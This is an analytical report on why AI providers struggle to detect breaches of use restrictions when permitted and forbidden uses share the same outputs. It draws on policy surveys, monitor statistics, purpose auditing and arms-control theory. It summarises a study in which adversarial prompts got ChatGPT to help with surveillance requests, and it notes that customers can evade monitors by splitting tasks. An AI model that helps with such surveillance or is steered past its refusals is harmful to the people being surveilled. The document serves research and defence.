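# Enforcing use restrictions on AI models when permitted and forbidden uses share the same outputs

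## What is a use restriction, and when do permitted and forbidden uses share outputs?

In this report, a use restriction is a rule that forbids using an AI model for a particular purpose or application, regardless of what the model writes. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (providers) set these rules for the people, firms and public agencies (customers) that use their models to write text and code. Customers agree to the rules in exchange for access. The rules commonly forbid fraud, harassment and breaches of privacy, and some providers also forbid uses involving weapons, surveillance, political campaigning or medical advice.

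Providers enforce their rules largely by monitoring the exchanges between customers and models. But many purposes forbidden by use restrictions need exactly the same output as permitted ones. In those cases, a provider can't tell from the exchange whether the customer has broken the rule, however carefully it reads.

### Rules on content, on users and on use

Most providers combine three kinds of rule in one document, and detecting a breach requires different information for each kind.

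A content rule, such as "no working malware", forbids an output regardless of how it will be used. A monitor, meaning any person or program that examines use for signs of a breach, has all the evidence it needs in the exchange itself, though it may still judge badly because code can hide what it does.

A user rule forbids a class of customer, such as sanctioned firms, children, or residents of certain countries. The text of a conversation seldom reveals whether a customer belongs to that class, but the provider can demand a passport or a company registration before the first request. False papers and shell companies will get past some checks, but the provider is still checking an existing fact about someone it deals with directly.

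Whether a customer complies with a use rule such as "no mass surveillance" depends on facts outside the exchange with the model: whose records the customer holds, how many other people the same programme covers, what legal authority the customer has, and what happens to the answer after someone copies it into another system. Some of these facts may not exist yet when the model answers, because a customer can draw up a list for one purpose and reuse it for another a year later.

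Use restrictions cover much more than spying. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveys providers' policies and gives several examples. AI21 Labs prohibited customers from automatically posting its model's text to any public website with an audience of more than 100 people. Six developers prohibited customers from training another model on the outputs. Google banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". A paragraph of text doesn't show how many people will read it, whether someone will train a model on it, or whether the person it describes consented.

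The line between content restrictions and use restrictions is not always clear. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi prohibited only verifiable disinformation spread with intent to harm, so what looks like a content rule also depends on intent. Klyman points out that bans on toxic text generally apply to customers who ask a model to write it, but not to those who ask a model to classify it.

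### One output, two uses

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency gives a model phone records, travel bookings and an address file. The analyst asks it to merge the entries for one named person and list everyone that person has been in touch with over the past year. The model matches names, numbers and dates and returns a table of contacts.

The named person might be a foreign intelligence target whom the agency may lawfully investigate, in work that the provider's rules allow. Or the person might be one of several million residents whose records the agency is working through one by one, in a programme that the provider forbids. The request and the table are the same in both cases. The table is therefore a shared output, meaning that the same content serves both a permitted and a forbidden use.

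In its guidance on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), Anthropic forbids customers to track people's activities or movements "without notification or consent", and to compile personal information into profiles based on sensitive characteristics. A table of contacts does not show whether anyone gave notice or consent. The wording of a policy can also make it hard to tell which uses are allowed. For this reason, when Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it removed a set of exceptions for back-office and analytical tools in law enforcement that had sometimes caused such confusion. The revision did not change the substance of the restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

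Permitted and forbidden uses also share outputs in ordinary work. A script that scans a company's servers for a known flaw and then tries to exploit it is a security test if the company asked for one and an intrusion otherwise. An email that announces a limited offer and links to a payment page is marketing if the product exists and fraud if it does not. Whether each use is permitted depends on facts outside the script or email.

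A customer's explanation of a request does not reliably show whether the use is permitted. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers a question from biology: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone trying to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Wybitul argues that the harm depends on who asks and why, and that safety systems now infer both mostly from what the user has typed, which a dishonest user can invent. The analyst can write "this person is a lawful target" at the top of the request, and a model can take that sentence into account, but either kind of analyst can write it.

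Some outputs have so few innocent applications that a provider loses little by banning them outright, and a rule about content can then replace a rule about use. Permitted and forbidden uses tend to share outputs when the output is an everyday tool and the wrong lies in the choice of target, the lack of authority or consent, the scale, or the falsity of a claim. In those cases, banning the content also blocks the permitted uses. Klyman cites Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model, which ruled out uses related to operating heavy machinery that present a risk of death or injury. Read literally, the clause could cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Bans on drug-related content can likewise hamper social services that try to make drug use less dangerous.

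### How usage policies bind customers

The document that lists a provider's rules is its usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy. Providers make it binding in one of two ways, Klyman explains: they incorporate it into the terms of service that a customer accepts, or into the copyright licence under which they release a model. A breach then entitles the provider to act. Anthropic warns that it may "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a customer's access, in wording that appears in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of a series of company assessments by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.)

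Model cards and model behaviour policies are easy to confuse with usage policies. A model card describes a model and may name uses its maker did not intend, but it is not a contract. A model behaviour policy governs how the model behaves, such as which requests it refuses. Refusing requests is a natural way to enforce a content rule, but it enforces a use rule only when the customer reveals the purpose.

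Usage policies are also harder to enforce when someone other than the developer runs the model. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own machines, where the developer has few ways to see how it is used. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which puts the licences in doubt. Cloud companies resell models from many developers, each with its own prohibitions, and Klyman found little evidence that these companies had built the tools to enforce them all.

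Large customers can negotiate their terms. Anthropic's policy lets the company tailor its restrictions to the public mission and legal authority of certain government customers, and in 2026 the company publicly disagreed with one government customer, the US Department of Defense, over its limits. Custom terms are rarely public, so an outsider who reads the published policy may not know which rules apply to whom. Legislators can also prohibit a use directly, as the European Union has done for some practices, and the ban then does not depend on the provider's contract.

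### What providers disclose about enforcement

Klyman's survey describes policies as they stood in April 2024, so it is now useful mainly as a record of how the practice began. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line and coded 127 distinct prohibitions, counting rules on content as well as on use. Anthropic's policy had the most, at 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute's had the fewest, at 6. Prohibitions on misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, while those on surveillance and weapons each appeared in only 7. Providers could also change their policies. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that had prohibited "military and warfare" uses.

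Developers disclosed much less about enforcement than about the rules. In an earlier blog post with the same title as the paper, Klyman reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers had disclosed how they enforced their policies in 2023, and that 2 of the 10 gave users any justification when enforcing them. Disclosure looked better in a second round in 2024, when 10 of 14 developers disclosed some high-level details, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users received a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

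Those figures come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, five of which covered usage policies. The average score on those five was 69%. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use its model and for what. The other three indicators cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. The companies earned 19 of a possible 39 points on these. Only Anthropic earned all three points, and Meta earned none.

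Even a full score is weak evidence that enforcement works well, because the index team rewards disclosure, and a company that openly admitted to not enforcing its policy would get the same points. Disclosure can also get worse over time. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2024 account of its enforcement described human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans, while its far sparser 2025 account mentioned that the model can refuse to call its image generator. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also records no published procedure for reporting incidents of misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed its largest government contracts.

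The numbers that companies publish are large and hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM credited Anthropic with disclosing 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. But Anthropic acts against breaches of its general terms and regional limits as well as its usage policy, so the total is not a count of forbidden uses. It also doesn't show how many forbidden uses went unnoticed.

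The ban on child sexual abuse material, by contrast, is almost purely a content rule, because a program can compare a file with a list without any information about the sender's purpose. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic lists 12,614 reports that came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material over the same months. No comparable list exists of tables of contacts that belong to unlawful programmes.

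### Detecting, proving, stopping and deterring

People often conflate four questions about enforcing a use restriction: whether the provider can detect a breach, prove one, stop one in time, and deter customers from trying. The answers can differ even for the same rule and customer.

Detecting a breach means noticing that something may be wrong. When permitted and forbidden uses share an output, a monitor who sees only the analyst's single request has no basis for flagging one use and allowing the other. Detection then has to rely on other evidence, such as a pattern across many requests, knowledge of the customer, or a tip from inside the agency.

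Proving a violation requires more evidence, because the customer may deny the charge, and how much more depends on the sanction. A provider can close a consumer's account on fairly weak evidence and let the user appeal. Ending a contract with a government department, or suing the department, requires evidence that would persuade a third party, and in the running example that evidence is in the agency's own files.

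The analyst has the table of contacts seconds after requesting it, and a suspension the following week does not take it back. To prevent the harm altogether, the provider must block the output beforehand, on suspicion alone, which means refusing some permitted work. The value of a late response depends on the use. Cutting off a surveillance programme halfway through several million residents still protects the other half, whereas an intruder may need only one working script.

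A use restriction deters customers who think the risk of exposure outweighs the gain from breaking it. An employee, a journalist or a court may expose a breach even if the provider does not. Klyman argues that policies influence conduct even without enforcement, because most users do not want to produce forbidden material and companies avoid legal risk, though the average individual user is unlikely to change their behavior much. A large firm may therefore obey a rule even if its provider could never detect a breach. But a fraudster can open a new account each time the provider catches them.

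## What can a monitor infer about purpose from requests and outputs?

A provider that runs its own model can usually read what customers send and what the model returns, and this text sometimes reveals the customer's purpose. When it doesn't, a result from probability theory gives the lowest error rates that any monitor could reach.

### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an answer is safe usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. Every sentence could come from an ordinary office email. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails entirely only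 by refusing to write any emails.

They find the same pattern in other fields. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, and an accurate summary of a true news story can serve a disinformation campaign. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, where the output is wrong regardless of its use.

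Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person agreed. Many developers block all nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worth the loss of legitimate uses, but that a ban on writing emails would not be.

Refusing more requests also hurts people defending themselves. One user may ask a model to polish a scam email, while another asks for a reply that will waste the scammer's time. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots about security, calls this a "two-sided detection problem" because a model tuned only to refuse malicious requests will turn away more people who need help.

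### What ChatGPT answered about surveillance

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to requests for help with surveillance. Its 110 prompts drew on reports of real surveillance systems and covered seven categories, including camera networks, monitoring software, the profiling of individuals and the inference of private traits. Half asked for help in plain language, and half used adversarial wording intended to get past refusals. Hussain and Vincent ran the prompts on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, each in a fresh session without logging in. One person judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

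ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 direct prompts and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones, or 73 of 110 overall. It helped most often when a prompt combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Two AI models judged the same answers and agreed with the human 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

Hussain and Vincent chose prompts by trial and error to get a range of answers, so the overall rate of 66% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general. The website did not disclose which version of the model answered. Because each session was new and anonymous, the study did not test whether OpenAI would notice a pattern in one customer's account.

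The total also combines two kinds of cases. In some, the prompt stated a covert or repressive aim, so ChatGPT had evidence of the purpose and still helped. In others, the prompt read like ordinary engineering, such as a request for a system that matches faces across 500 camera feeds. Hussain and Vincent point out that facial recognition unlocks phones and serves border control as well as covert monitoring, and that an analysis of who contacts whom can find fraudsters or dissidents. They conclude that a yes-or-no score for compliance can't capture this dual use. Better training could stop a model from answering prompts that state a repressive aim, but it could stop answers to the face-matching request only by also turning away lawful customers.

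### The lowest error rate a monitor can reach

Let P be the probability distribution over the exchanges a monitor sees under permitted use, and let Q be the distribution under forbidden use. The total variation distance, TV(P,Q), measures how far apart they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of exchanges under P and under Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no exchange could come from both.

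Every monitor flags some set of exchanges. Its false alarm rate is the probability of that set under P, and its miss rate is 1 minus the probability of that set under Q. The sum of the two rates is therefore 1 minus the difference between the probabilities, and that difference can't be larger than TV(P,Q). Hence:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P,Q)

The same limit applies to a monitor that sometimes flags at random, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of monitors that each flag a fixed set. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written essays, reports the equivalent result that a detector's catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. The best possible test reaches the limit exactly, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted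 Dense Cycles* (2024) uses in this form.

The intelligence analyst asks a model for a table of one person's contacts. If such requests and tables have the same distribution in lawful investigations and in the forbidden programme, the distance is 0, so the two error rates must add up to at least 100% and no monitor can do better than chance. The provider can flag nothing and miss every breach, or flag everything and stop all the lawful work. To catch 90% of the forbidden requests, it must also flag at least 90% of the permitted ones.

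Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help. If a thousand requests from a lawful investigation have the same joint distribution as a thousand from the forbidden programme, a monitor still can't use them to tell the two apart.

The limit applies to the best possible monitor, and real monitors can do much worse. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs that AI agents write and then leave running, with built-in checks that should raise an alarm when a program starts to fail. In one arcade game, the agents' checks missed 52% of failures, while a general monitor that read the same records missed 5%, so the records contained evidence that the checks did not use. A provider therefore can't conclude from a monitor's poor performance that permitted and forbidden uses look alike.

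### How small differences add up

Now suppose the two uses differ only in how often analysts ask about a second, unrelated person, which they do in 50% of sessions in lawful investigations and 60% of sessions in the forbidden programme. The distance is then 0.1. A monitor that flags every session with a second person raises false alarms on 50% of permitted sessions and misses 40% of forbidden ones. These error rates add up to 90%, the lowest possible sum.

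Over 100 independent sessions, a lawful team would produce about 50 such sessions on average, and the forbidden programme about 60. If the monitor flags any team with 56 or more, it wrongly flags about 14% of lawful teams and misses about 18% of forbidden ones. With 400 sessions and a threshold of 221, both error rates fall to about 2%. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* also cites a general rule that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance for one sample is δ. For a distance of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 samples.

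This is the best statistical news for a provider, but it depends on several conditions:

- The provider must be able to link the sessions to one customer. A fraudster who opens a new account every week starts the count again.
- The sessions must be independent. A hundred copies of one automated request carry little more information than one.
- The forbidden use must make up enough of the customer's activity. If only 5% of an agency's sessions belong to the forbidden programme, the distance between this agency and a wholly lawful one falls from 0.1 to 0.005, and the rule of thumb rises from 100 sessions to 40,000.
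- The provider must know roughly what both uses look like. A company that builds a detector for machine-written text can generate as many samples as it likes. A provider can't sample the forbidden uses that it has never discovered, and the ones it has caught may be the clumsy ones.

### Why most flags are wrong when breaches are rare

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. If 1,000 of 10 million sessions are forbidden, a monitor that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 1% of the permitted sessions will flag 900 forbidden sessions and 99,990 permitted ones. Only about 0.9% of its flags will be correct.

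If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 16,800 hours, or eight people working full time for a year. Reviewers would also struggle to judge sessions that contain only a shared output, because they would be reading the same text as the monitor.

A second signal with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. Suppose the provider acts only when both signals flag a session. The second signal also flags 810 of the 900 forbidden sessions the first one caught, but only about 1,000 of the 99,990 permitted sessions the first one flagged by mistake. About 45% of the sessions flagged by both signals are therefore forbidden, but the provider now misses 190 forbidden sessions instead of 100.

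Two signals are independent in this sense if a permitted session that triggers the first is no more likely than other permitted sessions to trigger the second, and the same holds among forbidden sessions. Two programs that read the same conversation are rarely independent. If both react to a named person next to a list of phone numbers, they will make the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, the second signal repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, and most of the gain disappears.

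| Monitor | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| Two signals that share 30% of false alarms | 810 | about 30,000 | 2.6% |

A useful second signal about purpose has to come from a source other than the requests and outputs, such as billing records, a victim's complaint, or a check on who the customer is.

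The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour by AI models, puts malicious requests at roughly 8% of all requests in real use and grades monitors at that rate. At 8%, about 89% of the example monitor's flags would be correct. But the 8% covers many kinds of malicious request, and any single forbidden purpose, such as mass surveillance by a government customer, is presumably much rarer.

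*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a monitor with a catch rate close to the one in the example. The monitor is a small program that checks a model's internal states, as the model runs, for signs that it is helping with a cyberattack. When set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult collection of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. If these rates held for whole sessions in the example, only about 0.2% of flags would be correct. Ordinary sessions would probably set off fewer false alarms, but the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01% before most flags were correct.

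Because breaches are rare, overall accuracy is also a misleading measure. In the example, a monitor that never flags anything misclassifies 1,000 sessions, while the one that catches 90% of breaches misclassifies 100,090. More evidence may not change this at first. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) proves that, when one case is more common than the other, for some pairs of distributions even the best verdict after many observations is no more accurate than always guessing the common case. A provider therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one breach, and that number will be different for sending a warning email than for cancelling a contract.

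### Purpose as a plan

The calculations so far treat purpose as a label attached to a session. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, the computer scientists Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) asked what that label means in medical privacy. American health privacy law lets a hospital use a patient's record for certain purposes, such as treatment, but an auditor checking compliance sees only what the staff did. Tschantz and colleagues wrote that the auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action", because a physician may do exactly the same things for different purposes.

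The following year, Tschantz, Datta and Wing turned this into an auditing method in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012). Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. They represent planning with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. Each purpose has its own reward function, which measures how well an action serves that purpose. The best plans have the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The paper also excludes plans with redundant steps.

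To check whether someone acted only for a permitted purpose, an auditor works out the best plans for that purpose and compares them with the log of the person's actions. If none of these plans could have produced the log, the person broke the rule.

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice. He takes an X-ray, which shows the problem 90% of the time and lets him diagnose it at once. Otherwise he must send the record to his practice, whose test gives a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

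If the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician sent the record anyway, the auditor has found a violation. Counted from the X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12γ, and sending the record first reduces this to 12γ², so no best plan for treatment includes sending it. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record is the best plan for treatment, but a physician who cared only about the referral fee would also have sent it. The audit is then inconclusive, and the physician has what the paper calls "tenable deniability".

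What a log can prove depends on how the rule is worded. Under a rule that permits only treatment, a log that fits no treatment plan proves a violation, but no log can prove compliance in practice, because some other purpose might have led to the same actions. Under a rule that forbids profit, a log that fits no plan for profit proves compliance, and any other log is inconclusive. Many use restrictions, including "no mass surveillance", have this second form, so a provider could sometimes establish from the log alone that a customer complied, but could not prove a violation that way. The paper suggests that auditors of such rules concentrate on logs that are consistent with the forbidden purpose but not with any permitted one.

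A longer record helps a monitor distinguish two purposes only if it includes points where they would lead to different actions. The analyst's single table of contacts is consistent with both an investigation and a programme that covers everyone, but the next requests may not be. An investigator would probably follow up the contacts that look important and drop the rest, while a programme that works through the population would move to the next name on its list. Similarly, the first clear X-ray lets an auditor identify a physician who refers every patient, but the auditor could never identify one who refers only the unclear cases, however many records he reads.

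The method is hard to apply outside small examples. The auditor needs a model of the customer's situation, including what the customer knew and which other actions were available. A provider seldom has this for a hospital, let alone an intelligence agency. The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, which Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge is false, so an honest investigator who plans badly could fail the audit.

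The computation also grows quickly. In another of their examples, a physician who remembers his last three actions, with three patients on file, faces 625 possible states, and one audit took between 4 and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. Five actions and five patients would produce 117,649 states. Faster computers shorten the audit but give the provider no information about what the customer knew.

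To check whether their definition matches ordinary usage, the authors surveyed people recruited online and analysed 187 responses. Participants read a hospital policy that allowed staff to share a record with a specialist only for treatment, then read four short stories in which a case worker shared the record. The case worker's sole goal was to treat the patient in two stories and to cut costs in the other two. The treatment succeeded in one story of each pair and failed in the other.

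When the case worker planned for treatment and it failed, 95% of people said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker planned to cut costs and the patient happened to get better, 71% said the case worker had broken the policy and 24% said the case worker had obeyed it. Most people judged by the plan, not the result. But they knew the plan from the stories, whereas a monitor usually has to guess it. A publicly visible result, such as the capture of a terrorist, would not show whether the search that found him was permitted.

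### What conversations, files and tool calls reveal

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He also argued that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor think investigating an account afterwards is much easier than judging each request. An account may contain hundreds of queries, and an analyst may be able to compare them with an attack that has since happened. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to a model that must decide immediately, from one request, whether to answer.

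The amount of context has also grown since they wrote. In their phishing example, the model writes an email and has no information about the page behind the link. An AI agent doing the whole job might also build the page, set up the server and read the passwords that come in. It does this through tool calls (requests for another program to run a command, open a file or search the web), which the provider may be able to record. A script that exploits a flaw is ambiguous on its own, but much less so if the agent has also opened a signed agreement for a security test, or a folder of other people's stolen passwords, in the same session.

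Customers also state their purposes. Hussain and Vincent mention accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025, whose users asked for help with a monitoring tool and with sales pitches that described sending its findings to the Chinese authorities. Few innocent customers would make such an admission, so it is good evidence of a forbidden purpose. Wybitul noted that anyone can type a claim of innocence, which makes such claims weak evidence.

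Models don't always use the evidence they get about purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the apparent intent is benign, ambiguous or malicious. A set counted as safe only if the model answered all three versions safely. Every model scored lower on this measure than on its average for single prompts, and privacy was one of the two weakest areas. Models' answers to ambiguous prompts also changed when the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. If a monitor relied on such a model's judgement, its results would depend partly on how the customer worded the request.

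Monitors that follow an agent's actions have given more encouraging results. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors told to judge what an agent did could separate harmful from harmless records in both parts of a synthetic test, although they also flagged cases where the agent had refused to help. A customer can split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. On such tasks, these monitors raised their first flag during the harmful stretch in only 33% to 50% of the harmful records.

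Results from the Reflection AI monitor suggest that context can help reveal a user's purpose, but the test left out passages whose purpose was unclear. Alfano and colleagues treat some techniques, such as network scanning, as harmful only when the user's purpose is. Their monitor takes earlier messages into account, and it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. Another AI model supplied the correct answers by reading the conversation up to each passage and working through a series of questions about the company's policy. When the possible answers led to different verdicts, the passage received no label and the monitor wasn't scored on it. The 93.1% therefore excludes the passages that matter most when permitted and forbidden uses share the same outputs.

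A monitor can infer more about a customer's purpose when the customer gives the model more of the job. Someone who asks an agent to plan and run a fraud from start to finish has to reveal most of the scheme. An agency that wants only a table of contacts can keep the reason for the search, the legal authority and the length of the list in its own systems, because the model will do the work just as well without them.

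## What has arms control learned about limiting things with two uses?

Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did. A rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Most arms control agreements limit something that also has a permitted use, so negotiators have had to decide what to check and how much each side must reveal.

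### Telling attack from defense

Much of the theory goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, names Jervis as one of two writers who inspired much of the later debate. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a country that fears invasion buys tanks, and its neighbour, seeing that those tanks could be used to invade, buys tanks too. Both countries end up worse off, although neither wanted a war.

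Jervis argued that two conditions largely determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another army and take its land than to defend one's own. The second is distinguishability, or whether observers can distinguish weapons and policies that protect a state from those that let it attack.

The two conditions produce four possible worlds:

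- **Offense has the advantage and observers can't tell the difference.** Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this.
- **Defense has the advantage but observers can't tell the difference.** States still alarm each other, but less, and they can often all be reasonably secure. Jervis thought most of history looked like this.
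- **Offense has the advantage and observers can tell the difference.** Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning of an attack.
- **Defense has the advantage and observers can tell the difference.** States can protect themselves without threatening anyone.

Distinguishability, meaning whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, bears directly on use restrictions. Jervis thought that it lets peaceful states recognise one another, gives them time to react while an aggressor builds up its forces, and allows them to write a treaty that bans the weapons most useful for attack. The offense-defense balance has little bearing on use restrictions, because a provider and its customer are not military rivals.

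He also showed that whether states can tell offense from defense depends on which weapons they choose to build. A land-based nuclear missile could retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so owning one revealed little about a state's plans. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and a state that wanted to destroy enemy submarines needed anti-submarine weapons instead. A state that relied on submarine missiles and bought no anti-submarine weapons was visibly giving up the option of a first strike.

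### The objection that intent decides

Critics reply that most weapons serve both attack and defense, and that only the owner's intent separates the two. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 ran into this problem when it tried to limit "offensive" weapons, and it failed. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its troops.

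Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* uses railways, modern artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons to challenge the habit of classifying inventions as favoring either attack or defense. The distinction may be even harder to draw in cyber operations. A Cato Institute commentary calls it "entirely empty" there, partly because American cyber forces defend their networks by operating outside them, in ways that can look like attacks.

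Defenders of the theory have given two answers. One is that some weapons and equipment clearly favor attack or defense, even if the border between the two is blurred. Fortifications can't occupy another country. Lynn-Jones notes that equipment for building bridges under fire is useful almost only to an army crossing rivers in enemy territory. Most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars also agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker, even though a defender could use them.

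Lynn-Jones's other answer is that weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but the theory doesn't need to classify them because the offense-defense balance can be measured by cost. He imagines an annual exercise at a US Army training centre in which a defending commander gets a fixed budget for any weapons on the market, and the attacker's budget rises until the attacker wins reliably. The ratio of the two budgets would measure the balance.

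That answer defends the theory of war but doesn't help much with arms control. A treaty that bans offensive weapons has to classify weapons as offensive, and Lynn-Jones accepts that such bans may not fully fit his version of the theory. The objection about intent is therefore strong against rules that classify individual items but weaker against rules based on a state's whole force, because a state with many forts, few tanks and no bridging equipment can't easily invade anyone, whatever it intends.

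Whether outsiders can infer a state's intent, even from its whole military force, remains disputed. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a split between "defensive realists", who think a state's military posture can reveal its aims, and "offensive realists", who think it can't because aggressors have every reason to hide theirs. Much depends on how much an aggressor must give up to disguise its aims.

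### When would checking reveal too much?

Jervis compared two military uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe apply distinguishability to the difference between military and civilian uses, and add a second dimension, which they call integration. They argue that a state needs enough information to catch cheating but won't accept checks that expose its other secrets.

How easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge this distinguishability by four features: whether the two versions look different, whether makers develop them in different ways, whether users deploy them in different places or patterns, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, so a foreign intelligence service can count battleships from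 a distance. Many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so someone has to get much closer to tell them apart.

Integration determines how much unrelated information that closer look would expose. Integration is high when a technology is cheap and used for many purposes across the armed forces and the economy. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for armed drones may learn how the country's other drones work, what equipment is kept near them, how many more the factory could build in a war, and how a commercial manufacturer designs its batteries. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns a lot about the nuclear programme but little about the army.

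Together, the two dimensions give four predictions, which Vaynman and Volpe compared with the history of arms control. They covered 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated distinguishability and integration as low or high, with separate integration ratings for military and civilian use. They then examined whether states reached an agreement and how they checked compliance.

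| Type of technology | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | 2 | Agreements in both (long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology) |
| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart, wide use | 16 | Agreements in all 16, with limited inspections or none, though victors imposed three on defeated countries |
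| Hard to tell apart, wide use | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification; none on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space technology |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone" because states can't tolerate the checks that would catch cheating. They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

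The five technologies that are counted twice all moved from one group to another. Rockets and space technology are the most persuasive evidence, because the same rival states were negotiating before and after the change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

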